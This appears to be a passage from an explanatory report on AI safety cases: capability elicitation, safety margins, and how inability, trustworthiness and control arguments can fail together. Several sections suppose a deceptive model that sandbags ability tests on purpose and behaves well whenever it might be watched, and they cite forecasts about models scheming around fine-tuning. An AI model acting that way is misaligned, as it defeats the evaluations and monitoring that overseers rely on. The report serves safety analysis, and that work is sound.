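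Testers must also have enough time and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's elicitation rules. It records methods such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons-related tests. Allowing five attempts is better than allowing one, but a persistent attacker could make thousands.

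"State of the art" is also hard to define when some of the skill of elicitation is difficult to write down. The AI Security Institute gives its testers a checklist covering prompts, scaffolding and tools, but treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

In addition to good tests, the Code requires a safety margin that allows for three problems: testers may underestimate the model's performance (*c*), people may improve it after the tests (*u(T)*), and safeguards may stop adding difficulty (*r*). The margin for an inability argument only has to allow for the first two, because the argument doesn't depend on safeguards.

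Developers must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities. If both are low, the developer may have an inability argument. If the risks are low only with safeguards in place, the developer is relying on control, even if it calls the case something else.

### When two arguments fail together

Developers can combine arguments so that one still holds if another turns out to be wrong. This helps less if the arguments would go wrong for the same reason.

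Suppose an inability argument has a 5% chance of being wrong and a trustworthiness argument has a 10% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that there is a 2% chance that the model is deceptive, and that a deceptive model would fail the ability tests on purpose and behave well whenever anyone might be watching. Both arguments would then be wrong. If we keep their individual totals at 5% and 10%, and assume that their other errors are independent, then

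P(both wrong) = 0.02 + (0.05 − 0.02)(0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.022

The first term is the chance of deception, and the second is the chance that the model is not deceptive but both arguments are wrong for unrelated reasons. The combined risk is now about 2.2%, more than four times as high, although neither argument has become less reliable by itself.

| Chance of a deceptive model | Chance that both arguments are wrong |
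|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the trustworthiness argument is wrong whenever the inability argument is, so it provides no backup at all.

A reviewer can't tell from the label "inability" how large this shared risk is. The risk is smaller if the developer trained the model on correct answers before testing it, because the inability argument then depends less on the model's honesty.

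Inability and control arguments can share an error too. Suppose the crossword model solves 70 clues in tests but can actually solve 99. Winning the prize takes enough skill to solve 90 clues if there is no filter, or 98 if there is one. The company would wrongly conclude from the test score that the model was too weak to win in either case. An argument based on a filter that blocked every clue, however good the model was, would not depend on the score.

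RobotCorp's planned code review does not rely on a score in this way. Barrett and colleagues treat sandbagging as a problem for the inability argument but not for the review, because the review examines the code that the agent actually writes. They still have to show that the automated checks miss different faults, since several tools that miss the same fault are no better than one at catching it.

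### Confidence in the cyber template

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, looked for a way to measure confidence in Goemans and colleagues' cyber inability template. They used Assurance 2.0, as DeepMind's outside reviewers later did, and applied its calculations to a small part of the template.

That part is the claim that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depends on three narrower claims: that monitoring will detect every new attack within a day, that staff will update the safety case within five days, and that the developer will take the system offline within a day of finding that it is no longer safe.

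The developer needs evidence for each narrower claim and a justification for each step of the reasoning, which makes seven components. If their errors are independent and each component has a probability *p* of being right, all seven are right with probability p⁷. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer needs

p⁷ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.993

So each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Adding up the doubts is more cautious but gives almost the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers would find this level of confidence very hard to reach, and the full safety case has many more components.

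They state that both calculations assume independence, but the second does not need to. The chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of each component's chance of being wrong, however the components are related. Shared causes can even help. If the same well-funded team handles monitoring and shutdown, the two are likely to work or fail together, so the chance that everything works is higher than the first calculation suggests. Shared causes are a problem for backup arguments because only one of the backups has to be right, and a shared cause can make them all fail together.

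The researchers also estimated the probability that particular objections to the template were correct, by having 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play different experts and revise their forecasts over up to five rounds. The average forecast was 71% for the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% for the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

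On 100 general forecasting questions, the method's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the human forecasting site Metaculus. Repeated runs on the template also gave similar answers. But 50 copies of one model probably share many mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues also expect that more work on the safety case would answer or reduce most of the objections.

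The seven-day claim relies on safeguards, so the 99.3% figure describes how hard it is to be confident in a control argument. A developer who could show inability without that claim would not need the claim's seven components, but would still have to justify the choice of proxy tasks, the elicitation and the margin.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could become more confident in a claim by supporting it with arguments that rely on different mechanisms. For example, two monitoring methods justify more confidence than one if each can detect attacks that the other misses.

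### Writing the claim

An inability claim such as "Our model cannot solve prize crosswords" is badly written. It omits the version of the model, how hard anyone tried to make the model succeed, where and for how long the claim applies, and how small a chance of success counts as "cannot".

RobotCorp's control case makes a more precise claim. It puts the probability that one identified coding agent will cause unacceptable harm over three months at less than 1 in 10,000, and it defines that harm. The team acknowledges that it has not yet justified that figure, but stating a number lets a reviewer ask where it came from.

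The crossword company could write its claim in a similar way, calling its model Larch 1.2:

> There is less than a 5% chance that anyone will win the newspaper's weekly prize between 1 January and 31 March 2027 by having Larch 1.2 solve the crossword. The claim covers use on any computer, with internet access and without the newspaper's filter. It allows for 1,000 attempts in total, $10 of computation per attempt, the best crossword software available on 1 December 2026, fine-tuning on 50,000 solved clues, and a further 10-point rise in the model's score. The company will reassess the claim if it changes the model or learns that people can exceed any of these limits.

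The limits should come from an estimate of what readers could realistically do. If the company chose 50,000 clues because that was all it had, the claim would be precise but might not cover a reader who has more.

The limit of 1,000 attempts also needs an explanation. It may be realistic because the prize is only a dictionary, so few people would bother to cheat. If the limit depends on a cap on the company's website, the company should classify the argument as a control argument.

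The end date is useful only if the company can withdraw the model in April. If it published the weights, the claim would have to stay true for as long as the newspaper offered the prize.
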